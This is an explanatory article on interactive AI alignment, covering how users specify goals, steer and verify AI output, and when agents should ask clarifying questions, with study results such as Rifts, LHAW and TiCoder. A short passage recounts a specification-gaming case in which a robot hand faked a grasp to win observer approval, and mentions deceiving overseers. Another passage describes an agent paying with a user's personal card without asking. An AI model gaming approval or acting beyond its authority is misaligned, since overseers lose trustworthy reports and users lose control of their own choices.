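# Interactive AI alignment: conveying goals, steering the process and checking the result

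## What is interactive alignment?

Interactive alignment is the process by which a person brings an AI system into line with a goal during use, through the system's interface. The person states what they want, finds out how the system has taken the request, influences how it does the work, and checks what comes back. Michael Terry, a research scientist at Google, and colleagues, most of them also at Google, put the idea forward in October 2023. On their account, aligning an AI system is partly a problem of interface design. (Psycholinguists use the same phrase for a separate theory, about how two people in conversation come to describe things in the same way.)

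### Two fields and a cycle

Terry and colleagues described AI alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI produces the outcomes its creator or user intends, without undesirable side effects such as harm to other people or to society. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, traces the concern back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He warned in 1960 that if people give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interfere with, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Much of the research since then has focused on the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a language model that follows written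 instructions.

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems that people use well. Researchers in the field build interfaces and watch people attempt tasks with them. Bad interfaces can be dangerous. Investigators partly blamed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on the interface between the operators and the machinery.

Both fields try to get a desired result out of a machine, and Terry and colleagues connected them by describing computer use as a simple cycle of three steps. The user gives the system some input, the system acts on it, and the user assesses the result and decides what to do next, which may mean repeating the cycle. In *Interactive Alignment and the Design of Interactive AI*, the abstract of a seminar talk at MIT, Terry used the cycle to identify three places where designers of AI systems could focus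 their effort, one for each step.

### Norman's two gulfs

HCI researchers analysed this cycle long before modern AI. The best-known account is in *Cognitive Engineering* (1986), by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. *Cognitive Engineering* begins by observing that people hold goals in psychological terms while machines have physical controls and states, and the two often don't match.

His simplest case is a bath with two taps. The bather cares about the water's temperature and rate of flow, but the taps control the flow of hot water and the flow of cold. Total flow is the sum of the two and temperature depends on their ratio, so to make the water hotter at the same rate of flow, the bather has to turn both taps. If each tap has its own spout, it is also hard to tell when the mixture is right. Manufacturers solved both problems with a single spout and a single lever that moves one way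 for flow and another for temperature.

Norman called the two sides of this difficulty gulfs, an image he credited to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins. The Gulf of Execution lies between a person's goals and the input that a system accepts. To cross it, the user forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions, carries them out and makes contact with the controls. The Gulf of Evaluation runs from the state of the system back to the person's goals. To cross it, the user perceives the state, interprets it, and compares the interpretation with what they wanted. A designer can bridge the gulfs by building controls and displays that match how people think, or a user can bridge them by learning to plan and interpret in the machine's terms.

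Another of Norman's examples is closer to the situation of someone using a modern AI system. His refrigerator had two compartments and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", but each control affected both compartments. The instructions gave no hint of the mechanism, and he had to wait 24 hours to see the effect of changing a setting. Because he didn't know how the refrigerator worked and feedback came so late, he found it almost impossible to operate.

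### From operations to outcomes

Norman assumes that the user works out the actions, as users generally did for most of the history of computing. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen (2023) divides that history into three periods by type of user interface (UI). In batch processing, from about 1945, people submitted a complete set of instructions, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected the output the next morning. From about 1964, people and computers took turns, one command at a time, and the graphical interfaces of today's computers and phones still work that way. Generative AI began a third period, which Nielsen calls "intent-based outcome specification", in which the user describes the result and the system determines the steps.

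Nielsen's example is a request for a science-fiction magazine cover showing a cowboy dressed as an astronaut, with two red moons above him. He estimates that an illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands to make it. An image generator gave him four candidates in a few seconds. The shift to this style of interaction, which Terry and colleagues call declarative, prompted their proposal.

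A user who makes a single request can notice and fix problems only once, at the end, rather than after each of hundreds of commands. Nielsen, who disliked the space suits in his pictures, pointed out that users who do not know how a system produced a result may find it harder to correct. His later essay *Intent by Discovery* describes the user's role as having moved from operator to supervisor. He argues that execution now takes little effort and that judging the result is the bottleneck.

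Terry and colleagues illustrate the change with the example of asking a code-generating model to "write a TODO app", a program that keeps a list of tasks. A programmer who builds the app by hand chooses the platform and writes each function, and so knows what is in it. A person who types those four words gets dozens or hundreds of lines of code that they did not write. Each of the three kinds of alignment covers one part of what that person now has to do.

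### The three kinds of alignment

**Specification alignment** concerns what the system should produce. Terry and colleagues describe it as a process in which the user specifies a goal or the system infers one. The user then checks whether the system's interpretation matches their own, and the two refine it until the match is good enough. For example, the request "Write a TODO app" leaves the target platform, features and visual design open. Terry and colleagues call the basic goal, a TODO app, the outcome specification. Anything else the user cares about, such as the app running on a phone, falls under constraints and desiderata. Specification alignment also includes the user understanding what the system can and cannot do.

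Alignment is separate from how well a system performs the task. An image generator may produce photorealistic pictures that leave out details the user asked for, so quality is high but specification alignment is low. It may also produce a poor picture that includes every detail.

The confirmation can come after the system acts. Code is easy to discard, so a system may do best to generate a version of the TODO app at once and let the user amend the request or the code afterwards. Where an action is expensive, has safety implications or cannot be undone, Terry and colleagues want the user to see the plan before the system proceeds. They speak of "appropriate levels of alignment" because an interface that made people settle everything in advance would get in the way of the work. Even a system built for one task needs some specification alignment. For example, an AI that grades prostate cancer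 has a fixed goal, but its interface can still remind doctors which problems it does and does not solve.

**Process alignment** concerns how the system produces the outcome, and it requires that the user can view the process, control it, or both. Terry and colleagues divide it into means alignment and control alignment. Means alignment concerns whether the method is acceptable, meaning safe, affordable and consistent with the user's values. For example, a person might have no complaint about a TODO app the model built, but reject the method because the app relies on a paid service or sends each user's tasks to an outside company. Control alignment concerns whether the system gives the user useful and usable control over what it does, such as letting them change how the app stores its data without starting again.

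PromptPaint, a research tool for making images from text, offers this sort of control by letting a user apply one prompt for the first third of the generation process and another for the rest. Process control can also help with specification, since a list of the operations a system is about to carry out shows how it has interpreted the request. Specifying an outcome is still distinct from controlling the process, because different processes can lead to the same outcome. When the real process is hard to control, the authors suggest offering a simplified, editable stand-in called a surrogate process.

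**Evaluation alignment** means helping the user verify and understand the output. For the TODO app, Terry and colleagues list four things a system could do: comment the code, write a plain-language summary, diagram the program's architecture, or run the program and show what happens. They separate verification support, which helps a person judge whether the output meets the goal, from comprehension support, which helps a person understand the output itself. Running the app and adding a few tasks partly verifies it. Someone who has to maintain the code also needs to understand it, which requires much more support from the system.

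The gap between the two widens as systems improve. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move that baffled expert commentators, and only later analysis showed how good it was. Terry and colleagues expect more cases where an AI gets the right result but people struggle to see why or whether it is right.

The authors meant the scheme for describing existing interfaces and finding what they lack, and they apply it to Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Its "variations" command produces more images like a chosen one, which helps users with specification after they have seen a result. Its "chaos" parameter changes how diverse the images are, which gives users a little control over the process, but they can't tell from the interface what a given value will do. Midjourney has no special support for evaluation, and perhaps needs little,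 because people can take in a picture at a glance. The authors suggest that the interface could still link each object in the prompt to its place in the image. Their analysis, based on the product's features and documentation, makes a fair case that designers can use the vocabulary to find gaps in an interface. Only user studies can show whether users do better once those gaps are filled.

### Three gulfs in place of two

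Terry and colleagues match each kind of alignment with a gulf, extending Norman's two gulfs to three. The Specification Gulf is the gap between the outcome a user has in mind and the system's version of it. This gulf was wide in early large language models, which could continue a text but were not especially good at following instructions. Developers narrowed it by instruction tuning, further training on instructions and suitable responses. Designers can also narrow it through the interface, by having the system ask users about their goals before it starts.

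The Process Gulf comes from the difference between how people do a task and how an AI does it. A diffusion image generator starts from pure visual noise and turns it into a picture in small steps, and hardly any illustrators work that way. A user who wants to intervene halfway has to work with unfamiliar operations and representations. The Validation Gulf is the difficulty of verifying and understanding the output. It arises when the output exceeds the user's expertise or when its form does not suit human perception. For example, a programmer may be able to review several hundred lines of code for a TODO app but would still review it faster with a diagram.

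The Specification Gulf and the Process Gulf together make up what Norman called the Gulf of Execution. Users of conventional programs expressed their goals by choosing the operations, so there was less reason to separate the two gulfs. Once the system chooses the operations, stating the goal and controlling the work become different tasks. The Process Gulf also affects evaluation, since showing the reasoning steps that led to a model's answer can help a person assess that answer. Good design could bridge Norman's gulfs, but Terry and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully close theirs once AI systems become advanced enough.

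Some of the practical advice here was already familiar in HCI. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, recommended that systems acting on a guess about what a user wants should resolve key uncertainties through dialogue and be easy to start and stop. In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, including that a system should make clear what it can do, support efficient correction, and make clear why it acted as it did. Terry and colleagues sort several of these under their three headings. They add to the earlier work by organizing the advice around the steps of the interaction cycle and connecting it to the alignment problem.

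### Two versions and a review

The proposal exists in two versions with different wording. The first, from October 2023, used the terms specification alignment, process alignment and "evaluation support". The authors deliberately left "alignment" out of the third term, explaining that this part did not concern aligning the AI or its actions. They included it because someone has to judge the output against the user's goals before the interaction can succeed.

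Shen and colleagues released their review in June 2024. It takes its working definition of AI alignment from the 2023 proposal, and Terry and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind co-wrote both papers. The team started from 34,213 records, mostly from 2019 to January 2024, and narrowed them to 411 papers. They concluded that alignment research in machine learning and philosophy often treats alignment as static and as running one way, from human objectives into the machine. They proposed a "bidirectional" framework instead. One direction, aligning AI to humans, covers the familiar work of training, steering and customising systems. The other, aligning humans to AI, covers how people and societies come to understand, criticise, collaborate with and adapt to such systems.

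Terry and colleagues revised their paper in September 2024, renaming the third part "evaluation alignment" and adopting the word "bidirectional" from the review. The substance of the third part hardly changed, since it still consists of helping users verify and understand what the system produced. The account of the gulfs changed more. The 2023 version had introduced the Process Gulf as an extension of Norman's two gulfs, and the revision set out all three. The review reached a machine-learning audience as *Position*, a NeurIPS position paper in which Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) urged researchers to say explicitly what they mean by "alignment".

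Other researchers have since adopted the vocabulary and broadened it. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) focuses on evaluation alignment. It uses the interface where people gave feedback on InstructGPT's outputs as an example, so the "user" in that example is someone whose judgements help train a model. *SPEAR* (2026), a position paper on AI agents (systems that plan, use tools and act on a person's behalf), includes the three kinds of alignment in a set of five questions. It also defines alignment more broadly, to include repairing a shared understanding over time and relying on the system to the right degree.

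### What the authors left out

Terry and colleagues limit their proposal to the people who use an AI system. They leave aside its designers and society at large, although they acknowledge that both have a stake. They mostly assume one user working with one system on one task, but they also sketch what would change for a team. Its members would have to agree on a specification among themselves as well as with the AI, and each might need a different explanation of the result. Terry and colleagues take their examples from products and research prototypes that were already in use, which are less capable than the systems that safety researchers tend to worry about.

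The proposal does not cover safety in that larger sense, nor does it cover specification gaming or deception. Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose. Shen and colleagues recount a well-known case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human observers approved. The hand learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. Deception, in which a system misleads the people who oversee it, is a more severe form of the same problem. Because the proposal excludes both, the checks that Terry and colleagues describe for a TODO app have to catch errors and misunderstandings, but not output that is wrong in ways that training has made hard to see.

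## Why do written requests fail, and when should the system ask?

Specification alignment usually begins with a written request of a sentence or two. People often give each other instructions as short as "Write a TODO app", and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard leaving out details as a common feature of language. A colleague can fill in the missing details from what they know about the person, or ask, but an AI system usually knows less about the person and rarely asks.

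### How a request fails

A request is ambiguous when it has more than one reasonable meaning and incomplete when it lacks something the system needs. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) separates the two by their effects. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a finished answer, though perhaps not the one the user wanted. With an incomplete request, the system cannot succeed until it gets the missing information.

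Pu and colleagues at Scale AI studied how AI agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks and found four kinds of gaps in the requests. The goal may be unclear, as in "Write the summary", which doesn't specify a subject or readers. A constraint may be missing, as in "List top customers", which doesn't say whether to rank them by revenue or by number of purchases. The agent may not know which input to use ("Use the latest dataset"), or it may lack context ("Send the report to the team", in a company with several teams). Ambiguity and incompleteness are hard to separate in practice. For example, "top customers" has several readings because it lacks a criterion. Many researchers call a request underspecified in either case if it leaves open choices the user cares about.

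A request can also be clear and complete but still wrong. Someone might ask for a TODO app that deletes each task once it is done, and realise a month later that they needed a record of finished work. Nothing in the wording would alert the system. Terry and colleagues count incorrect requests as part of the specification problem, but most experiments on prompting start from a correct request and remove parts of it, so they reveal little about this kind of failure.

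Some requests fail because the user doesn't know what the system can do. The icons and menus of a graphical program show the available commands. Designers call such cues affordances, and an empty text box has hardly any. Many chatbots display example prompts, but general-purpose models can do so many things that a few examples give little idea of their limits. In a public collection of chatbot logs, one user typed "Blackburn rovers vs West Bromwich albion prediction" to a model with no access to current information.

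Finally, the user may not have worked out what they want, in which case no system can get the undecided details from them. This is common when people look for information, because they often don't know enough to state the question precisely.

### What people leave out

According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the well-known early study *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, found that users consistently struggled to write prompts. They gave too little detail in their instructions and got unsatisfactory results.

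People still do this with much more capable systems. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who used a deep research agent, a system that plans searches, reads documents and writes a long report with citations. They selected conversations in which the researcher rewrote the question after seeing an answer, and compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version added information. Of those 176 first versions, 45% left out the scope, such as a time period or population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% omitted a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. These figures show what people leave out, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the study had only three participants and included only rewritten questions.

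Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. They gave the full and reduced versions to three agents, one of them running on GPT-5.4, and had another model score each answer against the full question. Scores fell significantly in most comparisons when a question lost its scope or when general words replaced its technical terms. Removing preferences made less difference. The citations still supported the agents' claims about as well as before, so the user could receive a well-sourced report on a broader or different question, usually with no sign that anything was missing. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor any document the agent had found, which suggests that the agents were filling the gaps from their training.

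Software developers often leave gaps in their prompts on purpose, expecting a model to fill them with common sense. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, where the figure was 70.7%, compared with 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

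The models' guesses also changed between versions. Yang and colleagues found that when the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, one version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the version before. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because performance fell by as much as 19% as more were added to the prompt. Automated tools that worked out which requirements to state, or how to state them, improved accuracy by 4.8% on average over standard methods. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow long prompts better, but a developer would still have to discover which unstated requirements the model happened to meet.

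### The gulf of envisioning

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) explains why users find it hard to write requests. Forming an intention is the second of Norman's seven stages of interaction. Interface researchers mostly took that stage for granted, because good designers tie each command to something a user is likely to want. A language model has no commands to suggest an intention, so the user must develop one and put it into words. The gulf of envisioning is the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model could do with it.

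Their example is "Write a toast for Taylor". A model can write a toast from that prompt, but it will probably be generic. In a better prompt, the user would say that Taylor is the speaker's best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, and that the toast should last about five minutes, include some humour and mention golf. To write that prompt, the user has to do much of the planning needed to write the toast.

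The gulf consists of three gaps. The capability gap is the difficulty of deciding what task to give the model and how it should do it. For example, a person who asks for a one-page summary of a two-page text may never consider which details to drop, though anyone writing the summary would have to. The instruction gap is the difficulty of expressing an intention in a prompt, because small changes in wording can produce quite different outputs. The intentionality gap is the difficulty of knowing what to expect from the result. A user who went straight from the goal to a finished toast never planned one, so they have little to compare it with and cannot easily tell whether the model could do better.

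Subramonyam and colleagues doubt that revising the prompt after seeing a draft is enough, because people tend to fixate on the first example they see and make small improvements to it, when something quite different might suit them better. In support, they cite a study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who spent time rearranging and touching the objects produced work that experts judged more original. They propose a specialised tool, designed around what a given task involves, that asks the user for whatever the prompt lacks, such as the intended audience.

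Subramonyam and colleagues support their theory of the gulf of envisioning with cognitive science and an analysis of three interfaces, but they did not measure the gaps in an experiment. The theory is still useful for judging when a question will help. For example, "Which platform should the app run on?" will help a user who left out the platform but knows the answer, but a user who has never thought about platforms may learn more by trying a first version.

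### Confirming before, during or after

Terry and colleagues distinguish three times when a user can confirm how the system has interpreted a request. The system can explain its interpretation before it acts, while it works or after it finishes.

*SPEAR* gives an example of confirming beforehand. A person at Columbia University in New York asks an agent for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference near Washington. The agent asks whether a flight from LaGuardia to Reagan National would do, for less than $400 and leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user replies that Kennedy airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent's proposal shows the user what it assumed about price, timing and airports, and correcting a proposal is easier than answering an open question about what "convenient" means. Similarly, a system that writes code can show the user tests that the program should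 pass.

Confirming during the work saves time because the agent can make progress while the user reads. The risk is that the agent reaches an important step before the user has spotted a mistake, so some agents pause at such points.

Confirming afterwards suits output that is easy to discard, such as a first version of the TODO app. For example, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, infers what a programmer wants from the surrounding code and comments and offers suggestions as they type. The programmer can accept a suggestion, look at another or ignore them all, so a wrong guess takes only a moment to dismiss. Agents that operate other software can do more harm, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) warns that agents that act too early on a vague instruction may make irreversible mistakes.

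### Horvitz's rule

The choice between acting and asking therefore depends on how confident the system is and how much harm a mistake would do. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) showed how to make this choice by calculation. His LookOut system worked with Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, based on about 1,000 earlier messages, half relevant to the calendar and half not. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

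Horvitz gave each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is the average of two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(act) = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Plotted against *p*, each is a straight line, and the system should choose the option whose line is highest at its current estimate of *p*. Acting is usually best when *p* is close to 1, doing nothing when *p* is close to 0, and asking in between. This is because a needless question does less harm than an unwanted action, but taking the correct action without asking is better than asking first. The points where the lines cross give the system two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and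 acting.

The threshold between asking and acting comes from setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for *p*:

*p*\* = C ÷ (C + B)

Here C is how much better asking is than acting when the guess is wrong, and B is how much better acting is than asking when the guess is right. The threshold rises when mistakes are more serious and falls when questions are more annoying.

For example, suppose a user has typed a request, so doing nothing is not a sensible option. A correct action is worth 10, a wrong one −30, and asking first is worth 6 whether or not the guess was right. Then C is 36 and B is 4, and the system should act only if its confidence exceeds 36 ÷ 40, or 0.9. At a confidence of 0.8, acting is worth 2 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30), so the system should ask. Now suppose the user can undo the action, so a wrong one is worth −2. C falls to 8, and the threshold to 8 ÷ 12,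 or about 0.67. At a confidence of 0.8, acting is now worth 7.6 on average, so the system should act.

The example simplifies Horvitz's method, which allows asking to have one value when the guess is right and another when it is wrong. For example, asking might be worth only 3 when the guess is wrong, because the user then has to explain what they wanted. The thresholds become about 0.89 for the serious mistake and 0.56 for the minor one. The value of asking thus affects the decision little when mistakes are serious and more when they are minor.

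The utilities also depend on circumstances. An unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and less bad on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds. It could also do less when it was unsure. For example, if it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose.

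The rule is harder to apply to a modern AI agent. LookOut had to estimate the probability of one goal, and it had examples to learn from. A request for a TODO app has many interpretations, and a language model may be overconfident about the one it picks. Even an agent that is confident about the user's goal may need to ask. In another of *SPEAR*'s examples, an agent finds that the company payment account has expired and books a flight with the user's personal card instead. The agent may have been right that the user wanted the flight, but it should have asked because the choice of card belonged to the user.

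### How often models ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, measured how people and models reach a shared understanding in conversation, which linguists call grounding. They used a model to label each turn in two sets of conversations between people and chatbots. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. Users asked the chatbots to clarify in 6% of theirs and corrected a misunderstanding in 18%. In one of the two sets, signs of misunderstanding were more likely after an earlier one. They appeared at the first opportunity in 12% of conversations, and after one such turn the chance of another was 30%.

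Shaikh and colleagues also analysed conversations in which a person acted as the assistant. These human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns as well, but their users had to correct them in only 3%. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that asking too few questions is not the whole problem. The chatbots also dealt with uncertainty by giving more than the user had asked for, which they did in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

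The team then built a benchmark called Rifts from 1,740 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening message alone, whether the user would go on to correct a misunderstanding, seek clarification, ask for more or do none of these, and they kept messages for which the prediction was right. A tested model scores a point for asking a clarifying question when the user went on to correct a misunderstanding or seek clarification, for asking a follow-up question when the user asked for more, or for simply answering when the user did none of these.

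The models that Shaikh and colleagues tested, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% on Rifts, below the 33% that random choice would score. They responded correctly to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but to only about 2% of the others. The small Llama 3.1 8B model rose to 54% when the prediction model flagged which messages called for a question. Part of that improvement comes from the test's design, because a similar prediction model had selected the messages. Rifts also measures whether a model asks, not whether the user benefits. For example, a model gets no credit for answering "What causes tailbone pain?" with a list of common causes, although that would satisfy many users.

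Newer agents don't ask much more often. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, all three agents, including the one on GPT-5.4, most often answered without any sign of having noticed a gap. When an agent did notice, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing a gap, perhaps because agents tend to notice only the most serious gaps. But Wen and colleagues scored the first answer and gave no user a chance to reply, and a stated assumption is most useful when someone can correct it, as in the flight example.

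Models sometimes fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but seldom mentioned the ambiguity when asked to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents made their answers more accurate but made them even less likely to ask. This is worrying for research agents, which constantly work with retrieved documents.

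Telling a model to ask is not enough either. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models instructed to clarify either did so for every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. They propose training models with two rewards. One depends on whether the model asks only when a request is ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, as calculated by a separate model. The second reward resembles Horvitz's reasoning that a question is worth asking to the extent that the answer improves the result.

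### What asking gains and costs

To measure how much asking helps, Pu and colleagues took tasks that agents could complete, removed one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and ran the agents with and without a tool for asking the user. The table covers one benchmark, in which agents work with a variety of software tools, and gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed at least once in three attempts. Three of the models score 100% with the full instructions because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that those three could do.

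| Model | Full instructions | One piece removed | One removed, could ask | Two pieces removed | Two removed, could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

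Every model did better when it could ask, but none recovered its original score. Four of the five gained much more from asking when two pieces were missing. Pu and colleagues suggest this is because the user had more information to give. Agents may also notice a large gap more easily than a small one. In a related test, vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to a confident wrong guess, while deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to spot.

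Asking questions has drawbacks, especially when an agent is supposed to work alone for hours. Pu and colleagues list three: questions interrupt the user's other work, the agent may have to wait for a reply, and too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models too little. More questions also don't reliably improve results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent questioned a simulated user before starting a programming task. Beyond a certain number of questions, performance often levelled off or declined because the extra answers added irrelevant or unusable information.

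Both experiments used language models as the users. The simulated user in *LHAW* could see the original instructions and the missing pieces, and answered any question about them correctly. Real users are slower, may ignore the question, and sometimes have no answer, so agents would probably gain less from asking them.

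## Can examples, tests and structured specifications state a goal better than prose?

When a user answers a clarifying question in words, the answer may be as ambiguous as the original request. A system can instead settle the point with a concrete example. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both programs fit the request, and a language model will typically write the first. The user can rule out one reading by writing down the result they expect for this list, and a computer can then check the program against that result.

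### What an example settles

In programming by example, a person supplies some inputs with the outputs they want, and the computer searches for a program that produces those outputs. In 2011, Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research described a version for editing text in spreadsheets, and Microsoft later added the feature to Excel as Flash Fill. A user with a column of full names types one or two surnames in the next column, and Excel works out the pattern and fills in the rest.

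An example specifies the output for one input and no others. Suppose a user wants a program that turns 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 3, 4. A program that deletes every 2 would do this, but the sentence "remove duplicates" rules it out, so a sentence and an example together specify more than either does alone. Someone who relies on examples has to supply enough of them to rule out every unwanted program. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which people found this difficult and their examples often failed to cover the range of inputs the program might receive.

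One remedy is for the computer to find an input on which the remaining programs disagree and ask the user about it. Researchers did this for small, specialised languages, such as the notation for text patterns, because software can analyse programs in those languages mathematically. No comparable tool existed for general-purpose languages such as Python. A language model can propose both programs and tests in these languages, and a computer can then run the tests to find where the programs disagree.

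### How TiCoder picks a question

TiCoder, a research tool built mainly at Microsoft, works this way. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe its steps:

1. The user describes a function in a sentence or two.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
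4. It picks the test that best splits the candidates and asks the user whether the test is right.
5. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". The last is for tests that make no sense, such as one that expects a square root for −4.
6. TiCoder removes every candidate that contradicts the answer, and returns to step 4 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests.
7. It shows the user the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the tests they pass, along with the tests the user approved.

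The choice in step 4 depends on a score. If P candidates pass a test and F candidates fail it, then

score = min(P, F) ÷ max(P, F)

The score is 1 when the test divides the candidates equally and 0 when they all behave the same way. A test that splits them evenly makes a good question because either answer removes about half of the candidates. If 99 candidates pass and one fails, the likely answer removes only one.

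Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate the method with a task from MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems. The task is to write a function that recognises text containing runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The wording leaves unclear how many runs there may be and whether the text may contain anything else. The reference solution allows exactly two runs and nothing else, so it accepts "aa_bb" but rejects "aa_bb_cc".

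Suppose the model writes three programs. Program A wrongly accepts a capital letter at the start, and also accepts more than two runs. Program B insists on lowercase letters but accepts more than two runs. Program C is correct. The model also proposes three tests, each of which expects the answer "true":

| Text in the test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello_world | A | B, C | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
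| aa_bb_cc | A, B | C | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| aa_bb | A, B, C | none | 0 ÷ 3 = 0 |

Only the "aa_bb" test is correct, but all three programs pass it, so asking about it would not eliminate any of them. If TiCoder asks about "aa_bb_cc", the user answers "fail", which removes both A and B. If it asks about "Hello_world" first, the same answer removes only A. The "aa_bb_cc" test then splits B and C evenly, scores 1, and leaves only C after one more answer. Without any answers, the ranking in step 7 would have put A first, because A passes all three tests, and C last. The model's two wrong tests were the useful ones because the user could reject them.

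A high score doesn't guarantee a useful question. In one MBPP task, the best-scoring test used an empty list. Of 80 candidate programs, 8 passed it, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The score ignores crashes, so it was 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73. The reference solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined", which eliminates none of the candidates.

### What happened when people used it

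Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 people and three MBPP tasks. For each task they prepared five programs, one correct and four with mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had to say which program, if any, was correct. Each person did all three tasks, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed all five programs. The second asked the participant to judge two tests before it showed the remaining programs. The third showed the inputs of the two tests and asked the participant to supply the outputs.

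| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.40 | 328 |
| Pass or fail questions | 0.84 | 284 |
| Participant supplies the output | 0.64 | 254 |

Only the 0.84 result differed significantly from the result without tests. The differences in time were not significant, so the extra questions didn't measurably slow people down. Participants reported significantly less cognitive load with both versions of TiCoder, on a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort, pace, stress and confidence. Tests also gave people a way to talk about the task. One participant working without them was unsure what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant and asked a vague question about multiplying neighbouring numbers, which they could only make clear by inventing an example.

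TiCoder had some built-in advantages in the study. The experimenters chose tests that each caught one or two wrong programs, so a participant who answered correctly had three or four programs to consider instead of five. Guessing would succeed between a quarter and a third of the time, compared with a fifth for the first assistant, but that gap is much smaller than the one between 0.40 and 0.84. More importantly, participants judged programs against a goal that someone else had written and they could ask about. The study shows that tests help people recognise code that meets a stated goal, but not that they help people work out a goal of their own.

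The sample was also small, with only 15 participants. The paper's table lists nine as academics and six as working in industry, but Lahiri, a co-author, describes all 15 as professional developers in his 2026 article.

### Why one wrong answer is so costly

One task explains much of the gap between 0.84 and 0.64. The task is to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. The first test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6, for which the right output is 0. All the participants who were shown the test with that output correctly approved it. Half of those who had to supply the output themselves wrote 3, presumably because they looked for a gap inside the list.

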